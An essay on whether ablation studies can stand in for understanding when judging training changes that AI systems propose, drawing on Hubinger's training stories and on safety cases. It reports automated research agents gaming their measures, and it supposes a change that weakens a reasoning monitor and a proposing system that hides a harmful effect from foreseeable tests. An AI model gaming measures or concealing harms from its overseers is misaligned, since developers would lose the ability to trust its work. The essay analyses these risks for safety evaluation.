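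Someone who wants to rely on ablations can reply to this study in several ways. Jonas and Kording warn against generalising from processors to brains, and neural networks differ from both. They also think removals would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, since each game uses many circuits at once. The test, whether a game starts, is also crude. Removing a transistor is like switching off part of a trained network, because the rest of the chip can't adapt. The study is therefore strong evidence against inferring a part's function from single removals, but weaker evidence against a bundle that includes combined removals and tests of rival explanations.

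Even this crude table would have some uses. In 89 percent of cases, removing a transistor had the same effect on all three games, so predicting the same effect on a fourth would probably be right most of the time. A manufacturer that only wanted to run these games could leave out any one of the 1,565 dispensable transistors. It couldn't safely leave out two, because one may be dispensable only while the other is present. Testing every pair would take about 1.2 million experiments.

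### What the tests leave out

A training recipe has the same problem with combinations. A new change to a recipe that already has 20 recent ones can interact with any of the 20, or with any of the 190 pairs among them. The bundle in the cost table tests three interactions. Researchers can use experience and theory to choose which three, but if nobody understands the new change, their choice is closer to a guess.

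More seeds and larger runs also do nothing for a property that nobody measured, such as the multi-hop reasoning that MiniMax's early tests of its hybrids missed. Search makes unmeasured properties more dangerous, because it favours changes that exploit the gap between the measure and the goal. Suppose that each candidate's measured gain is its real benefit plus a mismatch, an amount by which it raises the score without making the model more useful. If both vary independently around zero and follow normal distributions, then

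expected real benefit = measured gain × B² / (B² + M²),

where B and M are the standard deviations of the benefit and the mismatch. When the two are equal, half the measured gain of the winning candidate is real. When the mismatch varies twice as much as the benefit, only a fifth is. Luck disappears when a developer repeats the runs with new seeds, but the mismatch comes back every time, so the repetition seems to confirm the whole gain.

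Automated researchers find such gaps. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents outperformed human researchers, but they also gamed the measure in ways the team had not anticipated. If this is typical, the hard part of automated research will be designing measures.

A partial remedy is for someone else to choose extra tests once the design is final and keep them hidden from the agent. These tests become less useful if the developer reports the result after each failure and lets the agent try again, because the agent will soon be searching for ways to pass them too.

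### Adopting a change and predicting where it will fail

There is a good case for accepting a bundle when deciding whether to adopt a change. The developer needs the transfer claim only to be probable enough, and does not need the mechanism claim. Suppose that a bundle leaves a 90 percent chance that a change will save 10 percent of the computation in a full run, and a 10 percent chance that it will do harm. The expected benefit is positive as long as the harm wastes less than nine tenths of the computation in a full run. The team can limit the harm by stopping a run if its loss departs from the bundle's forecast.

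The bundle may take too much compute for a small developer. Ten percent of SmolLM3's main run is 27,648 GPU hours, so a 90 percent chance of saving that much gives an expected saving of 24,883 GPU hours. The bundle would take 24,264. For a run of that size, a set of tests that uses less compute would be wiser unless the team planned to reuse the change in later models. A company whose main run is a hundred times as large could easily run this bundle, although it would want larger tests in it.

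Predicting failures is harder, because a bundle supports forecasts only for conditions like those in its runs. Beyond them, a developer has to assume that a trend will continue. An engineer who knows that a transistor carries a digit from one column to the next when the chip adds can predict which programs will fail without it, including programs nobody has written yet. The table of removals shows only that most transistors behaved alike in three games. When nobody understands a training change, developers have only a table like this one. They may forecast correctly most of the time without knowing which cases will be exceptions.

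A false explanation can be worse than none. The Royal Navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice long before anyone knew about vitamins. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which are more acidic. Many doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy, but the limes were only about a quarter as effective as the lemons, and the preserved juice protected sailors poorly. A correct explanation would have prevented the mistake, and so would a new trial of the limes. Likewise, when developers replace part of a design they adopted on the basis of an ablation bundle, they should treat the old bundle as evidence about the old design and test the new one.

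### Repairing a design that nobody understands

Jonas and Kording took their idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. Lazebnik's standard was that people understand a system when they can repair it.

Ablations are often enough to locate a fault, as they were for the seed bug in SmolLM3. Hugging Face could fix that bug because the cause was ordinary code with an obvious purpose. If the cause had been a component that an AI system had proposed and nobody understood, comparing runs with and without it would still have identified it. The team could then have removed it, but they would have lost whatever it contributed. To remove the fault and keep the benefit, they would have needed to know which feature of the component produced each, or to search for a variant and put together a new ablation bundle.

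Faults in what a network has learned are harder still. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) points out that training and testing learned systems on specific cases gives limited coverage, and that short code patches can't remove all their errors. Further training can correct the cases a developer knows about, but testing those cases won't show whether the cause is gone.

A bundle is an adequate basis for repair when the developer can fall back on the previous design. Developers therefore have reason to adopt opaque changes one at a time and keep the older version working, because after twenty such changes, each tuned to the ones before it, removing the third may break the rest.

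### Side effects on safety

An ablation bundle is the poorest substitute for understanding when it is used to judge safety, because a developer may not know what to measure. Suppose an AI system proposes a component that carries more information from one token to the next inside the network. Benchmark scores rise, but the model writes down less of its reasoning, and a monitor that reads the written reasoning catches less. A developer who understood the component would probably expect this and test for it, but one who had only the scores would have no particular reason to.

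Adding safety tests to the bundle helps. Anthropic had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten common failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The methods improved scores on safety benchmarks without reducing the models' abilities. The best one also made a model safer in Petri, an audit of behaviour over several turns of conversation, and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. These results are a good part of a bundle because they include a second kind of measure and a test at another model size, and they are solid evidence about the ten failures.

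Some failures can't appear in a small test. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* compares the difficulty to studying human medicine on lab mice, since testing a system too weak to deceive people can't show whether a stronger one would. The larger runs in a bundle have the same limitation if the full model will have abilities that none of the test models have.

The bundle's author also matters. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A bundle provides evidence about the work. If the proposing system made honest mistakes, tests chosen by others have a fair chance of catching them. But a system trying to hide a harmful effect could design the change to pass any tests it could foresee, so the developer would need separate evidence about the system.

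### What ablations could add to a training rationale

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, set out in 2021 what a developer would have to argue before trusting a trained model. *Notes on How do we become confident in the safety of a machine learning system?* summarises his framework, which he calls a training story. A training story has two parts. The training goal describes how the desired model should work internally and why any model that works that way would be safe. The training rationale is the argument that the training setup will produce such a model. It relies on constraints, which every trained model must satisfy, and nudges, which make the desired model more likely than others that satisfy the same constraints.

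Hubinger's example is a network that recognises cats. The goal is a model that uses the same visual cues as people. A constraint is that the model must fit the training pictures. But a model that relies on fur texture could fit them just as well, so the rationale also needs a nudge, a reason to expect training to favour human cues.

An ordinary ablation can't test whether a design choice nudges training toward one kind of model over another, because it compares losses or scores, and both kinds may score the same. The test needs a measure on which they differ, such as how they classify pictures that combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues used such pictures in 2018 and found that standard networks classified them mostly by texture. When they retrained a network on images whose textures no longer matched the objects, it classified mostly by shape. This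 data ablation showed that the training images influence which kind of model training produces.

Ablations could also supply the sensitivity analysis that Hubinger asks for, which measures how far the result misses the goal if an assumption in the rationale is slightly wrong. A developer could vary the data, the learning rate or the model size and count how many of ten seeds still produce the desired kind of model. The rationale is fairly robust if all ten do under every variation, but not if three fail after a small change to the data, even if the average benchmark score stays the same.

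But ablations can't supply the goal. *A distillation of Evan Hubinger's training stories* shows why this matters with a proposal to make AI systems cooperative by training them in environments that reward cooperation. An ablation could establish that the reward makes them cooperate more, but the proposal still doesn't explain what would go on inside a reliably cooperative system, or why training would produce one instead of a system that cooperates only while it benefits from doing so. The tests couldn't distinguish the two, because both would cooperate throughout.

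Hubinger's framework therefore has no place for a bundle on its own. According to the *Notes*, the framework can't handle proposals that seek confidence in a model's safety without an account of how the model works. A safety case could in principle rely on a bundle without that account. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One of the paper's four kinds of argument is that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. A developer could support that argument by testing what a model can do, without explaining how it does it. For an opaque change to a weak model, these tests may be all the developer needs. The argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, and a large reported gain in ability from a bundle is evidence that the old tests need repeating.
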